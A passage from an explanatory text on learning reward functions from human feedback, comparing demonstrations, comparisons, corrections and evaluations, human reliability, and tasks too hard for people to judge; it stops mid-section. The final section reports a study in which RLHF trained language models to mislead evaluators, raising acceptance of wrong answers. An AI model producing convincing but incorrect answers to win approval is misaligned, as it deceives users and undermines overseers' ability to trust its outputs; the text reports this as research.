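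Once the learner has a choice set, it can start with a range of possible reward functions and raise or lower the probability of each according to how well that function predicts the person's choice. If β is very large, the person almost never picks a worse option, so every signal becomes a set of inequalities in which the chosen behaviour is worth at least as much as each alternative.

### Four routes

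Suppose a delivery robot can take four routes across a warehouse. Each route has two features, time and hazard, written as negative numbers because less of each is better. The person's reward function multiplies each feature by a positive weight and adds the results. Only the ratio of the weights affects the person's choices, so we can set the weight on time to 1 and call the weight on hazard k. If time is in minutes, k is the number of extra minutes the person would accept to avoid one hazard.

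| Route | Features (time, hazard) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−2, −3) | 2 + 3k |
| 2 | (−3, −1) | 3 + k |
| 3 | (−5, 0) | 5 |
| 4 | (−6, −2) | 6 + 2k |

The person demonstrates route 2. If they make no mistakes, route 2 is no worse for them than route 1, so 3 + k ≤ 2 + 3k and k is at least 1/2. It is also no worse than route 3, so 3 + k ≤ 5 and k is at most 2. Route 4 doesn't narrow the range further, because it is slower and more hazardous than route 2 and therefore worse whatever the weights. This one demonstration puts k between 1/2 and 2.

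If the learner had instead asked the person to compare routes 1 and 2, it would have learned only the lower limit on k. But it can also ask about two routes the person would never demonstrate. If the person prefers route 1 to route 3, then 2 + 3k ≤ 5, so k is at most 1. Together with the demonstration, this comparison narrows k to between 1/2 and 1.

Repeated demonstrations could not have done that, because route 2 is the best route for every k between 1/2 and 2. A person with k = 0.6 and a person with k = 1.9 would both demonstrate it every time. This uncertainty doesn't matter as long as route 2 stays open. If somebody blocks it, the robot has to choose between routes 1 and 3, and it needs the comparison to tell which one the person would want. Comparisons can't determine k exactly either. After all six possible comparisons of these routes, k could still be anywhere between 1/2 and 1.

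### Demonstrations lead at first, and comparisons can catch up

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) study the same trade-off more generally. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in the warehouse, and that people answer without error. Each signal then gives one or more inequalities that the weights must satisfy. The feasible reward region is the set of weights that satisfy every inequality so far, and its volume measures the remaining ambiguity.

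If we plot the weight on time along one axis and the weight on hazard along the other, the region is a wedge. After the demonstration of route 2, the wedge spans 37 degrees. Learning that the person prefers route 1 to route 3 narrows it to 18 degrees.

Larian and colleagues measured these wedges in a small grid of cells, using five randomly sampled signals of a single type at a time. Demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. A demonstration supplies many inequalities at once, because at each cell the person chose one move over all the others. Each of the other signals supplies only one inequality. (The experiment treats a correction as a two-way choice between the robot's path and the improved one.)

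With unlimited signals, the order changes. Comparisons leave the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. A full set of comparisons rules out everything that demonstrations can. Each inequality from a demonstration means that the best route from some starting point is at least as good as another route from that point, and comparing the two routes gives the same inequality. Comparisons can also rank two inferior routes, such as routes 1 and 3, which demonstrations generally can't. Comparisons also reveal more than corrections, because they can rank routes with different starting points, and more than emergency stops, because a stop concerns only what happens along one route.

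The result is strict only if at least one of the extra comparisons adds new information, which Larian and colleagues assume. The proof also covers only how one signal compares with each of the other three. Larian and colleagues got the order of those three from the regions they calculated for the example grid.

A developer can't collect unlimited signals. Comparing the best 10-step route with every alternative would take more than a million comparisons if each step has four possible moves, though most would be redundant. Larian and colleagues also tried budgets from 1 to 20 signals, with 100 random samples of each type at each budget. Comparisons came close to demonstrations at about 15 signals but did not overtake them on average at any budget, so the reversal proved for unlimited signals did not appear in these tests.

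Jeon and colleagues found an earlier changeover when the learner picked whichever demonstration or comparison it expected to narrow the possible rewards most. In their simulation, demonstrations were the best choice at first, but their benefit soon levelled off, and comparisons became the better choice within 10 queries. They averaged the results over 50 reward functions and used separate grids for testing.

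Both experiments count a demonstration and a comparison as one query each, although they may take very different amounts of time. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, so 15 comparisons would take about a minute. If a demonstration takes several minutes to set up and perform, it could reveal less per minute than comparisons do, even though it reveals more per query.

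### Why one environment may not be enough

Suppose all four warehouse routes include exactly one flight of stairs. Whatever weight the person puts on stairs adds the same amount to every route's score, so it cancels when the robot compares them. However many questions the person answers about this warehouse, the robot can't learn whether they mind stairs. In a second warehouse, where one route has stairs and another has a ramp, the robot would have to guess which one the person prefers.

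Larian and colleagues prove the general version. The difference between the features of any two routes in an environment is a direction in the space of weights, and feedback can only reveal the weights along such directions. If a second environment has a direction that the first doesn't, some incorrect reward function fits every possible signal from the first environment but gives a wrong answer in the second. Collecting more feedback of any type in the first environment cannot rule out that function.

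They also drew 200 small grids with the same two features but different layouts. The wedge left by all the best routes was a thin sliver in some layouts and wide in others, so the layout can matter as much as the choice of signal.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes another limit, which affects demonstrations more than comparisons. Suppose a robot that steps onto a polished floor stays upright half the time and falls half the time. One person assigns +1 to staying upright and −1 to falling, and another assigns the reverse. The step is worth zero on average to both, so both give the same demonstrations. If the robot moves to a building where it falls 90% of the time, the step is worth −0.8 to the first person and +0.8 to the second. Asking each person to compare a run in which the robot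 fell with one in which it didn't would have shown the difference, because they would be judging what happened and not just the decision to step.

Perfect demonstrations can still be enough for some purposes. Skalse and colleagues also show that the ambiguity they leave is exactly the ambiguity that is harmless when the learner only needs the best behaviour in the same environment. For example, a robot that will only cross one warehouse, with every route open, can learn all it needs from such demonstrations.

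### Choosing where to teach

Because teaching a reward function can require several environments, Larian and colleagues built an algorithm called Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching that selects both environments and signals. The teacher already knows the true reward function and wants to convey it with few signals. The algorithm lists every inequality that any signal could supply in the training environments. It then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most inequalities not yet covered, until the chosen environments cover them all. It picks individual signals within those environments in the same greedy way.

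They tested it on two families of 50 grids, one plain and one with lava, each grid with a different layout. They kept 10 of the 50 for testing and repeated the experiment 10 times. They measured regret, the true reward lost by following the learned reward function instead of the true one. For comparison, a second teacher sampled the same number of signals at random across environments.

With demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or emergency stops alone, the algorithm reached zero regret on the unseen plain grids and almost zero on the unseen lava grids. Random teaching left more regret in every case. With demonstrations, the algorithm used an average of 4.3 plain grids and 5.5 lava grids, while random teaching used 5.2 and 7.1. With comparisons, it used 6.3 plain grids and 7.5 lava grids, and with emergency stops, it used 5.8 and 12.0. In a map of results for the individual lava grids,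 emergency stops left an average regret of 0.188, while the other three signals left none.

The algorithm runs until it has collected every inequality available in the training grids, so its success at collecting them all was expected. The low regret on unseen grids is more informative, because it suggests that a few well-chosen environments can cover what matters in others of the same family. But the teacher was a program that already knew the correct reward function, and a real person who could write theirs down would have little need to teach it.

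With the random teacher, emergency stops did better than comparisons on the lava grids, even though comparisons are more informative in theory. The stops happened just before the robot entered lava, which carried by far the largest penalty. Two randomly chosen routes rarely differed in how much lava they touched, so most comparisons revealed little about this penalty. How much a signal reveals therefore depends on both its type and what the person has a chance to react to.

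### When the assumptions fail

The inequalities are valid only if people answer without error. Mistakes can make a signal more informative, because they can reveal how strongly a person feels. For example, a person with k = 0.8 whose choices follow Jeon and colleagues' formula with β = 1 would demonstrate route 2 about 53% of the time, route 1 about 29%, route 3 about 16% and route 4 about 1%. After enough demonstrations, the learner could tell that this person prefers route 1 to route 3, which a perfect demonstrator would never have shown.

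The same is true of comparisons. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons with this kind of error leave less ambiguity than unlimited perfect ones, because how often a person picks one option over another shows how much better it is. Perfect comparisons give only an order, which can be too little when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a person ranks outcome A above B and B above C. The ranking doesn't show whether they would rather have B for certain or an even chance of A or C, but a demonstration of that choice would. Larian and colleagues' test grids contained no chance events, so this weakness could not show up there.

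Learning what people want from their mistakes requires knowing what kind of mistakes they make. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof that, when actions vary continuously, a tiny error in the model of human behaviour can lead to an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes a safer approach. It allows each demonstrator to fall somewhat short of the best behaviour and keeps only the reward functions that fit all the demonstrators. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) shows that human error can also change which signal reveals more.

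If the learner is wrong about which options a person was choosing from, it can misjudge what they want even when they choose correctly among the options they know about. Suppose a person cares little about hazards (k = 0.2) but has never heard of route 1. They demonstrate route 2, the best one they know, and the learner, which assumes they knew about route 1, concludes that k is at least 1/2. Asking the person to compare routes 1 and 2 would have avoided the error, because they would have seen both. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that some errors of this kind do no harm on average while others are very damaging.

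The weighted-sum assumption is also strong, because it requires the designer to have listed everything the person cares about. If the person chose route 2 because it is quiet, and the robot has no feature for noise, the learner will wrongly attribute the choice to time and hazard.

Skalse and colleagues drop the assumption and let every step have its own reward, so more reward functions fit. One could give the robot an extra point for entering a hall and take it back when the robot leaves. Every complete trip through the hall would have the same total reward as before, so neither demonstrations nor comparisons of complete trips would reveal the difference. (This ignores discounting, which gives later rewards less weight and requires a small adjustment.) Comparisons of short fragments could reveal it, because a fragment might include entering the hall but not leaving it. With unlimited comparisons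 of fragments, and errors that follow the formula, the learner could recover the reward of every possible step.

The proof behind these results lets people compare any two trajectories, including ones that start in different places, but developers of language models normally ask people to compare answers to the same prompt. Corrections also start from the same prompt as the original answer, so under this restriction the argument that comparisons reveal more than corrections no longer applies. Unlike demonstrations, comparisons can still reveal which of two poor answers a person prefers, but someone has to produce both answers first. For a robot, comparing routes 1 and 3 requires a recording or a convincing simulation of a drive past three hazards.

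## Which signal do people give more reliably?

Even a signal that could convey a lot of information is of little use if people often get it wrong. Advice is reliable when the action a person suggests or performs is the best one, and an evaluation is reliable when its verdict is correct. Researchers can check this only in tasks with a known right answer, so most of the evidence comes from small games in which people teach a simple learner.

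### Steering a car and judging its steering

Bignold and colleagues compared the two signals using 20 university students with no experience of machine learning. The learner had to solve Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car starts in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on the right. The engine is too weak for the car to drive straight up, so the car has to rock back and forth to gain speed. At each step the learner can accelerate left, accelerate right or coast. The best policy is to accelerate in whichever direction the car is already moving.

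Ten students gave advice and ten gave evaluations, all after a five-minute introduction on how to solve the problem. At each step, they had 500 milliseconds to press one of two keys. Advisers pressed "left" or "right", and the learner did what they suggested. Evaluators pressed "agree" or "disagree" to judge the learner's last action, which added a point to its reward or took one away. Students could also do nothing, and they stopped when they thought the car had learned or when they got tired.

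The advisers were almost twice as accurate as the evaluators (t = 14.6, a very large gap relative to the variation within each group). They gave input on more than twice as many steps, and on almost twice the share of the steps available to them. They were also more confident in their own accuracy. Most people in both groups were happy with the amount of time they had spent.

If the advisers were almost twice as accurate as the evaluators, the evaluators were right at most a little over half the time, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. Tossing a coin between "agree" and "disagree" would have done about as well. Such labels would be nearly useless even to Griffith and colleagues' Advise algorithm, which allows for unreliable labels but can learn nothing from random ones.

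Ten people per group is a very small sample, and Bignold and colleagues used a lenient limit for significance, a p-value of 0.1146 or less instead of the usual 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large by chance if the groups did not really differ.) They justify the limit by the small number of participants, but 0.1146 is also the exact p-value for one of their results, the students' opinions of how well the learner followed their input. The difference in the share of steps (p = 0.11) is significant only under their limit. The difference in the number of steps (p = 0.037) is significant under either limit, and a result with a t of 14.6 would be significant under any reasonable test.

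The students already knew the solution, which is a bigger problem for generalising the result. Bignold and colleagues explained it so that everyone would start with the same understanding, but this also removed the main obstacle to giving advice, which is not knowing what to do. Someone who had never heard the solution might still have seen whether the car was getting higher up the hill.

### Late key presses

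Bignold and colleagues suspect that much of the gap came from timing. If a student takes too long to decide, the key press applies to the next step. Late advice is usually still correct, because the best direction rarely changes from one step to the next. A late evaluation may not fit the action it is applied to, because an untrained learner picks its actions more or less at random.

A rough calculation shows how much lateness could reduce the accuracy of evaluation. Suppose the learner chooses each of its three actions equally often and only one of them is right. Suppose also that a student judges every action perfectly, but always one step late. The verdict is correct only if two actions in a row are both right or both wrong, which happens with probability (1/3)² + (2/3)², or 56%. An equally late adviser would still be right nearly all the time. Lateness could therefore explain almost the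 whole gap between advice and evaluation, but only if nearly every press was late.

The location of the errors fits this explanation. Advisers made most of their mistakes near the middle of the valley, where the best direction changes, while evaluators' accuracy varied by location without an obvious pattern. Evaluators also had more to take in. An adviser can follow the simple rule of pushing the way the car is going, but an evaluator has to notice which action the learner chose and judge whether it was right.

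The two groups also faced different situations. Because the learner obeyed advice, the advisers' cars reached higher speeds and visited more of the possible combinations of position and speed. Students gave input most often in the situations that a car reaches once it behaves well, and Bignold and colleagues think both advising and evaluating are easier there. Good advice may therefore have made later advice easier to give.

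None of this applies to a thumbs-down on an email draft, because the draft stays on the screen until the user has decided. The experiment is good evidence that people struggle to judge a fast learner one action at a time, but it is weak evidence about slower tasks.

### When demonstrating is the rushed job

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal and colleagues put the time pressure on advice instead. Seven people aged 21 to 58 were shown a grid of 100 coloured tiles and the number of points each colour was worth. For each of five sets of point values, they gave five demonstrations by steering a circle to a goal with the arrow keys, and made five comparisons between two routes.

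The circle moved once every 167 milliseconds, which is less than the fifth of a second that people need to react, and it kept sliding in the same direction if the person pressed nothing. People could, however, plan their route for as long as they liked before starting. The comparisons had no time limit. The screen showed both routes and the number of steps each spent on each colour, so people could add up the points, and they made almost no mistakes.

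Ghosal and colleagues tested whether a learner should allow for this difference. Designers often set the rationality coefficient β to 1 for every kind of signal, but here the learner estimated β separately for demonstrations and comparisons. It found the β that made a person's feedback on four of the five sets of points most probable, then used this estimate to infer the fifth set.

With demonstrations, the learner inferred the points better when it used the estimated β than when it assumed β = 1 (p = 0.02). With comparisons, the difference was not significant (p = 0.34). The benefit was clearest when the learner could choose which signal to request (p = 0.0001), because the estimates showed that this person's comparisons were more reliable.

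These p-values compare two assumptions about β, not demonstrations with comparisons. The study can't show that people are generally better at comparing, because the researchers deliberately made demonstrating hard and comparing easy. All seven people also gave their demonstrations first, so any practice would have helped the comparisons. Nobody had to work out what they wanted, which is often the difficult part, because the points were on the screen.

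### Trusting people too much

Overestimating β usually does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a user values draft A one point above draft B but clicks on B by mistake, and the learner initially considers it equally likely that the user prefers A or B by one point. By the formula for reward-rational choice, the click multiplies the odds in favour of B by exp(β). If the learner assumes that β is 1, the odds become 2.7 to 1 for the wrong draft, and the user's next correct choice or two will easily reverse them. If it assumes that β is 5, the odds become 148 to 1. When the learner has only a handful of answers, as it did in these experiments, a single mistake can determine its conclusion if β is set that high.

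Setting β too low does less damage than setting it too high. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if a person makes no mistakes, their true reward function remains one of the best explanations of their choices whatever value of β the learner assumes. A low β just leaves the learner less certain. If the person makes a mistake, however, the probability of their choice under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. In simulations, overestimating β greatly reduced the learner's reward, while underestimating it hardly changed how well the learner behaved, though its estimates of the rewards became less accurate. They recommend erring on the low side when a good estimate isn't available, but a learner that sets β to 0 ignores people altogether.

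They also simulated a person who is equally reliable with every signal. The learner gained more information from a demonstration than from even the best comparison when β was high, but less when β was low. A person who demonstrates chooses among all possible routes, so one who errs often will probably pick one of the many mediocre routes that would be plausible under almost any reward function. In a comparison, the learner chooses the two options, so it can leave out uninformative ones.

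This advantage depends on the learner having some idea of what to ask. In a toy example that Ghosal and colleagues analysed, adding more things that the person might care about made a comparison more likely to concern something irrelevant to them, which favoured demonstrations. Still, the simulations are evidence against the common practice of always collecting demonstrations first and comparisons later, because comparisons can be the better place to start if the demonstrators are bad enough at the task.

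A single number for reliability, β, works best for random slips, but many human errors follow a pattern. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, people who cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience, and people who were overly optimistic. Estimating β helped with the first two biases but made little difference with optimism. For a person with both of the first two biases, it cut regret from 0.37 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is random behaviour. A learner given an exact model of the person's biases reached 0.05.

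Some biases should also affect one signal more than another. An optimist who expects a slippery floor to be safe will demonstrate a bad route across it. If the same person compares two finished journeys, one of which ended in a fall, their optimism does no harm because they have nothing to predict.

### Praise as a message

Evaluations can also mislead a learner when the person has made no mistake. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, contrast two accounts of what people do when they praise or scold. They may be setting rewards so that a learner that collects as much reward as possible ends up doing the task, or they may be sending messages about which actions are right and wrong. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), people judged a virtual animal's isolated actions in one experiment and taught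 it over time in another. Both experiments supported the second account.

Accurate feedback can fail when it is used as reward, because a learner that adds it up may get a higher total by going back and forth than by finishing the task. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that people in the 2019 research could not teach standard reinforcement learners to follow a trail across a grid of nine squares, often because the learners found such loops. An algorithm that treated the same feedback as statements about single actions would have gained nothing by looping.

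Chuang and colleagues then looked for the kind of learner that people teach best. They asked 749 online participants to train three virtual dogs each. Each dog had to learn to walk right, towards its home, from any of four tiles in a row. It started on the tile next to home, so if a participant rewarded it for going home, it would never see the other three tiles. The fastest method is to reward the dog for walking away from home until it reaches the far end, then teach it to come back. A program that taught optimally needed 11 steps on average.

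People had 40 steps per dog. Even with the easiest learner, they succeeded only 51% of the time, taking around 21 steps when they did. That learner ignored future rewards, and its latest feedback on an action almost replaced what it had learned about that action before. With a learner that gave future rewards a lot of weight, people succeeded less than a quarter of the time. Showing them in advance how each possible rating would change the dog's preferences did not significantly raise the success rate. Chuang and colleagues conclude that people expect a learner to react to feedback immediately and predictably.

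This result does not fit the communication account neatly. The experiment also included dogs that added up or averaged the feedback on each action, much as one might do with a series of messages, and people managed to train only 26% to 33% of them. One likely reason is that people had to praise the wrong direction and later take it back, and these dogs were slow to forget. The task was also an unnatural way to teach, because anyone who could talk to the dog would have told it in one sentence to go right from every tile.

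People's feedback also tends to be positive. In Bignold and colleagues' experiment, 66% of evaluations were positive on average, and every evaluator approved more often than they disapproved. Thomaz and Breazeal found the same tendency earlier, and Knox and Stone confirmed it. Bignold and colleagues take anything above 50% as a sign of bias, but that baseline is right only if half of the actions deserved praise. If a learner picks among three actions at random, a third of its choices deserve praise, while nearly all of a well-trained learner's choices do. People may also evaluate good actions and stay silent about bad ones, which would raise the percentage even if every evaluation were correct.

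Silence can therefore be a form of feedback. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) point out that some trainers use it this way, and designed two algorithms that take each trainer's strategy into account. TAMER ignores silence, so it would miss this feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment with the virtual dog showed that feedback also depends on how well the learner has been doing. Feedback from people who consistently reward improvement will look erratic if an algorithm interprets it on a fixed scale.

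People also use demonstrations to communicate. In *Showing versus doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found that people systematically change what they do when they mean to teach a task and not just carry it out. For example, someone teaching a cleaning robot to avoid a rug might make an exaggerated detour around it. If a shorter route also avoids the rug, a learner that expects the person to take the best route will treat the detour as a mistake and may lower its estimate of the person's reliability, even though the person took the extra steps to make the lesson clearer.

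### What people choose to say

Most of these experiments allow only one kind of feedback, but the teachers in Sumers and colleagues' game could type anything. They mostly evaluated and rarely gave commands, and they shifted from descriptions to evaluations as the learners improved. When the learners did badly on the sixth level, the teachers shifted back toward descriptions. People thus seem to save evaluations for a learner that is already roughly right, when "good job" is informative enough.

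The remarks people made most often were not the most useful. Sumers and colleagues gave computer learners one type of message at a time and tested them on 100 other levels. The best of these programs earned 58% of the maximum score after learning from descriptions, 50% after evaluations and 32% after commands. A description such as "pink circles are good" is true on every level, but a command such as "top left" applies to one layout, and the program has to guess what was good about the objects in that corner.

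These scores measure how well each type of remark transfers to new levels, which isn't quite the same as how often people get it right. The researchers did not filter anyone out, so the data included teachers who had misunderstood the task or sent irrelevant messages. The program also added assumptions to what teachers typed. If a teacher typed only "pink circles", it assumed that pink circles were good and that colours and shapes the teacher left out were not worth collecting. When 148 new participants taught the programs live, the one with these assumptions averaged 43% of the maximum score, almost as much as the human learners in the original game (44%).

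### Effort and frustration

People who are tired or annoyed may give worse feedback or stop giving it. Bignold and colleagues describe a study by Cakmak and Thomaz in which a machine kept asking its teachers questions. Some teachers said they began to "turn their brain off" or lost track of what they were teaching.

Krening and Feigh's participants found directing an agent less frustrating than judging its moves, and they also finished training it sooner that way. They blamed their frustration on feeling powerless, not seeing how the agent used their input, complicated instructions and slow reactions. Nobody mentioned training time or the agent's score. Most of these complaints concern what the agent did with the feedback. An agent that followed directions only some of the time would probably have annoyed people too, and Krening and Feigh report that earlier agents of this kind did.

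Advisers used only four words, "up", "down", "left" and "right". Evaluators could phrase their verdicts however they liked, and a program trained on film reviews classified each remark as positive or negative. An evaluation therefore had more chances to be misinterpreted before it reached the agent, even if the person's judgement was correct.

Different kinds of advice can also take very different amounts of effort. For *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Islam, Das and colleagues built a simulator in which five drones defend an airport against an intruder. Eleven people, most of whom knew nothing about drones, first gave demonstrations by controlling all five drones for 30 to 40 rounds. They then supervised a trained agent as it controlled the drones for the same number of rounds, and took over to correct the drones when they saw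 a need. After each part, they filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire.

The participants reported less mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration when they made corrections than when they gave demonstrations, and felt that they performed better. Physical demand was about the same. But the agent won most rounds by itself, which left people little to correct, and the demonstrations always came first, when the controls were new. The study shows that correcting a competent agent is easier than doing its whole job, but correcting a poor one might be harder.

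The corrections also made better training data than demonstrations. A new learner trained on 500 corrected rounds was winning more than 80% of the time after 1,000 practice rounds, while one without help needed at least 5,000. It also learned significantly faster than a learner given 500 human demonstrations. People had won only about 64% of the rounds they controlled alone, and Islam and colleagues kept only the winning rounds as demonstrations. The corrected rounds combined people's judgement with a trained agent's skill, so the faster learning can't be credited to the human signal alone.

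### Paid annotators

Annotators who compare a language model's answers can take longer than half a second to respond, but they have to decide what makes an answer good, and they often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the contractors who compared answers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

If two annotators want the same things, and each independently picks the better answer with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 73% corresponds to a p of about 84%. The true figure could be higher, because annotators with different tastes can disagree without either being wrong, or lower, because two people who fall for the same confident but false answer will agree with each other.

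Ratings are also inconsistent because people's standards shift. An annotator who has just read five terrible emails may give a mediocre one 7 out of 10, then give a slightly better email 5 after reading five excellent ones. The same annotator would prefer the second email if they saw the two side by side. A comparison avoids this contradiction because the annotator judges both emails by the same standard, but it doesn't show whether either email is good.

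The quality of a written answer depends on how well the annotator writes and how much they know about the subject. Unless someone checks the answers first, SFT trains the model on careless ones just as it does on good ones. Where other models now write most of the answers, the reliability of human writers matters mainly for the smaller sets of examples that people still write or check.

### Choosing a signal for the conditions

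When a learner acts several times a second, people can give directions more reliably than verdicts if they know what the learner should do and the right action stays the same for a while. If the right action changes constantly, late directions will be wrong too, and so will demonstrations performed at full speed. Recording the behaviour and letting people compare the recordings afterwards would then be better.

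When people have plenty of time, their skill matters more. Someone who knows what an email should say can fix a nearly finished draft more easily than they can choose a fair score for it. A person who can't write well may still be able to pick the better of two drafts, so their comparisons deserve more trust than their rewrites. It is harder to learn from someone who can neither do the task nor recognise a good result. Evaluations also become more useful as the learner improves, because a nearly competent learner can use praise to identify which habits to keep, while a beginner learns very little from it about what to try next.

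The published percentages are a poor guide to any new product because they come from novices playing simple games with learners that are now several years old. A developer can measure reliability directly by giving people a known goal and checking how well each kind of feedback matches it. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, 20 pieces of feedback of each type were enough to estimate β with an average error of about 0.05. However, people in this test pursue an assigned goal, and they may be more or less careful when the goal is their own.

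## What happens when a task is too hard for people to do or to judge?

Suppose the person who wrote to the plumber now asks the assistant to design a heating system for the house. They can't demonstrate a good design, because they don't know how to size a radiator, and they may not recognise one on paper either. But if the system is built, they will know in January whether it keeps the bedroom warm.

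Cases like this are why judging a task seems easier than doing it. When it is easier, a learner trained on people's judgements can become better at the task than they are, while one that only copies what people do tends to stop near their level.

### Why checking is often easier

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that producing an answer requires searching a vast number of possibilities, while checking requires looking at only one candidate. Anyone with a reliable checker can therefore also produce answers by proposing candidates until one passes. The only obstacle is the time this takes. Whether a faster method generally exists is the P versus NP question in computer science.

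*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the difference using two accuracies that developers can measure. Generation accuracy is how often a single answer from the model is right. Verification accuracy is how often a checker picks a right answer from several of the model's attempts. If a model is right 30% of the time and makes five independent attempts, at least one is right with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, so a perfect checker would raise accuracy to 83% without any change to the model. Training the model on the checker's picks can then make right answers more common on the first attempt.

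The checker doesn't need to know how to do the task. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every point in a network exactly once. These can be very hard to find but are easy to check by ticking off the points. Language models learned to identify valid cycles accurately without learning to generate them.

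In mathematics, a program can check proofs. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI's proof about Yang-Mills theory, a part of particle physics. The written version is 1,147 pages long. When a program checks every step, people mainly have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant.

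Few tasks are this convenient. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes computational problems from factual ones, where picking a name from a list is easier than remembering it, and from aesthetic ones, where nobody can measure quality objectively. Checking an answer can also take longer than producing it. Someone who has just read a long novel can summarise it in ten minutes, but a judge who hasn't read it needs days to check the summary properly.

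An unreliable judge can still help people choose among drafts. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) calculates how much quality improves when the draft with the judge's highest score is picked. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of ten drafts is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical one. A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality gives half of that gain, 0.77 standard deviations. In the paper's simulations, such a judge still gave half of the possible gain with 4,096 drafts.

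However, this calculation assumes that the judge is equally accurate no matter how the drafts are written. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* argues that a checker must be accurate, use few resources, and remain reliable when a learner trains against it. It argues that human raters and AI judges become unreliable if that training goes far enough.

### Summaries that people preferred to human ones

Learning from comparisons let a model outperform its demonstrators in an early OpenAI experiment, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started with about 123,000 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by the person who posted it. They trained models to imitate these summaries, then applied RLHF with about 65,000 human comparisons.

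Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation. It rose to about 65% for a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the comparisons, after a correction for the greater length of its summaries. Labellers gave a perfect score of 7 to 45% of that model's summaries, compared with 23% of the human summaries and 20% of those from an imitation model of the same size.

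The human summaries were not very hard to beat. Reddit users write them quickly for other Reddit users, and one in the dataset ended "terrified. What to bring with me, what to do?" The labellers followed detailed instructions about how faithfully a summary should convey the post, and the reward model learned their standard from their comparisons. The labellers may well have been able to write good summaries. The experiment shows that a learner can beat casual demonstrators by a standard they weren't trying to meet, which is a weaker result than beating people who are doing their best.

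Stiennon and colleagues were careful about the standard of labelling. Their labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

### How a copy can beat the original

Stiennon and colleagues also studied a set of news articles, on which a model trained only by imitation already surpassed the human reference summaries. The model copied heavily from the articles, which worked well because labellers preferred even an article's first three sentences to the reference summary.

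The researchers ran this model at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model's most probable outputs even more likely. Suppose 60% of heating engineers choose the right radiator for a room, 30% choose one that is too small and 10% choose one that is too large. A policy that has cloned them perfectly makes these choices in the same proportions. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The policy then picks the right radiator 78% of the time at T = 0.5 and 94% at T = 0.25. As T approaches zero, this share approaches 100%, so the policy makes the choice that would win a majority vote among the engineers.

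*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that sampling at low temperature can let a model outperform the experts it imitates. Their model, trained on records of chess games, sometimes played better than every player in the data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this "skill denoising" and adds two other routes. In "skill selection", the model relies on different experts for the subjects each knows best, and in "skill generalisation", it combines what they know to do something none of them could.

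Voting only removes errors that most people don't make. If 60% of the engineers chose radiators that were too small, a low sampling temperature would make the policy choose one that was too small every time. A customer who complained about the cold could correct that mistake without knowing how to choose a radiator.

Developers can also train a model to imitate only the best examples. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), researchers collected 100 written comments on a model's summaries, had a model use them to rewrite the summaries, and trained on the best rewrites. Evaluators preferred the results to human-written summaries 51% of the time, with an error margin of 5 points, which amounts to a tie. The figure was 44% after training on the original summaries. But a person or a model has to evaluate which examples are best, so the method's success is better evidence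 for imitation as an algorithm than for demonstrations as a signal.

### When a wrong answer looks right

A judge who can't check an answer can only reward it for looking right. If the learner can produce convincing answers more easily than correct ones, training may make its answers more convincing without making them more correct.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, all experienced readers, then had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was correct. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

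Wen and colleagues applied RLHF to models that had first learned by imitation, then compared the models before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments and another trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The evaluators didn't know which version had produced an answer, and they were paid more for correct verdicts.

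| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

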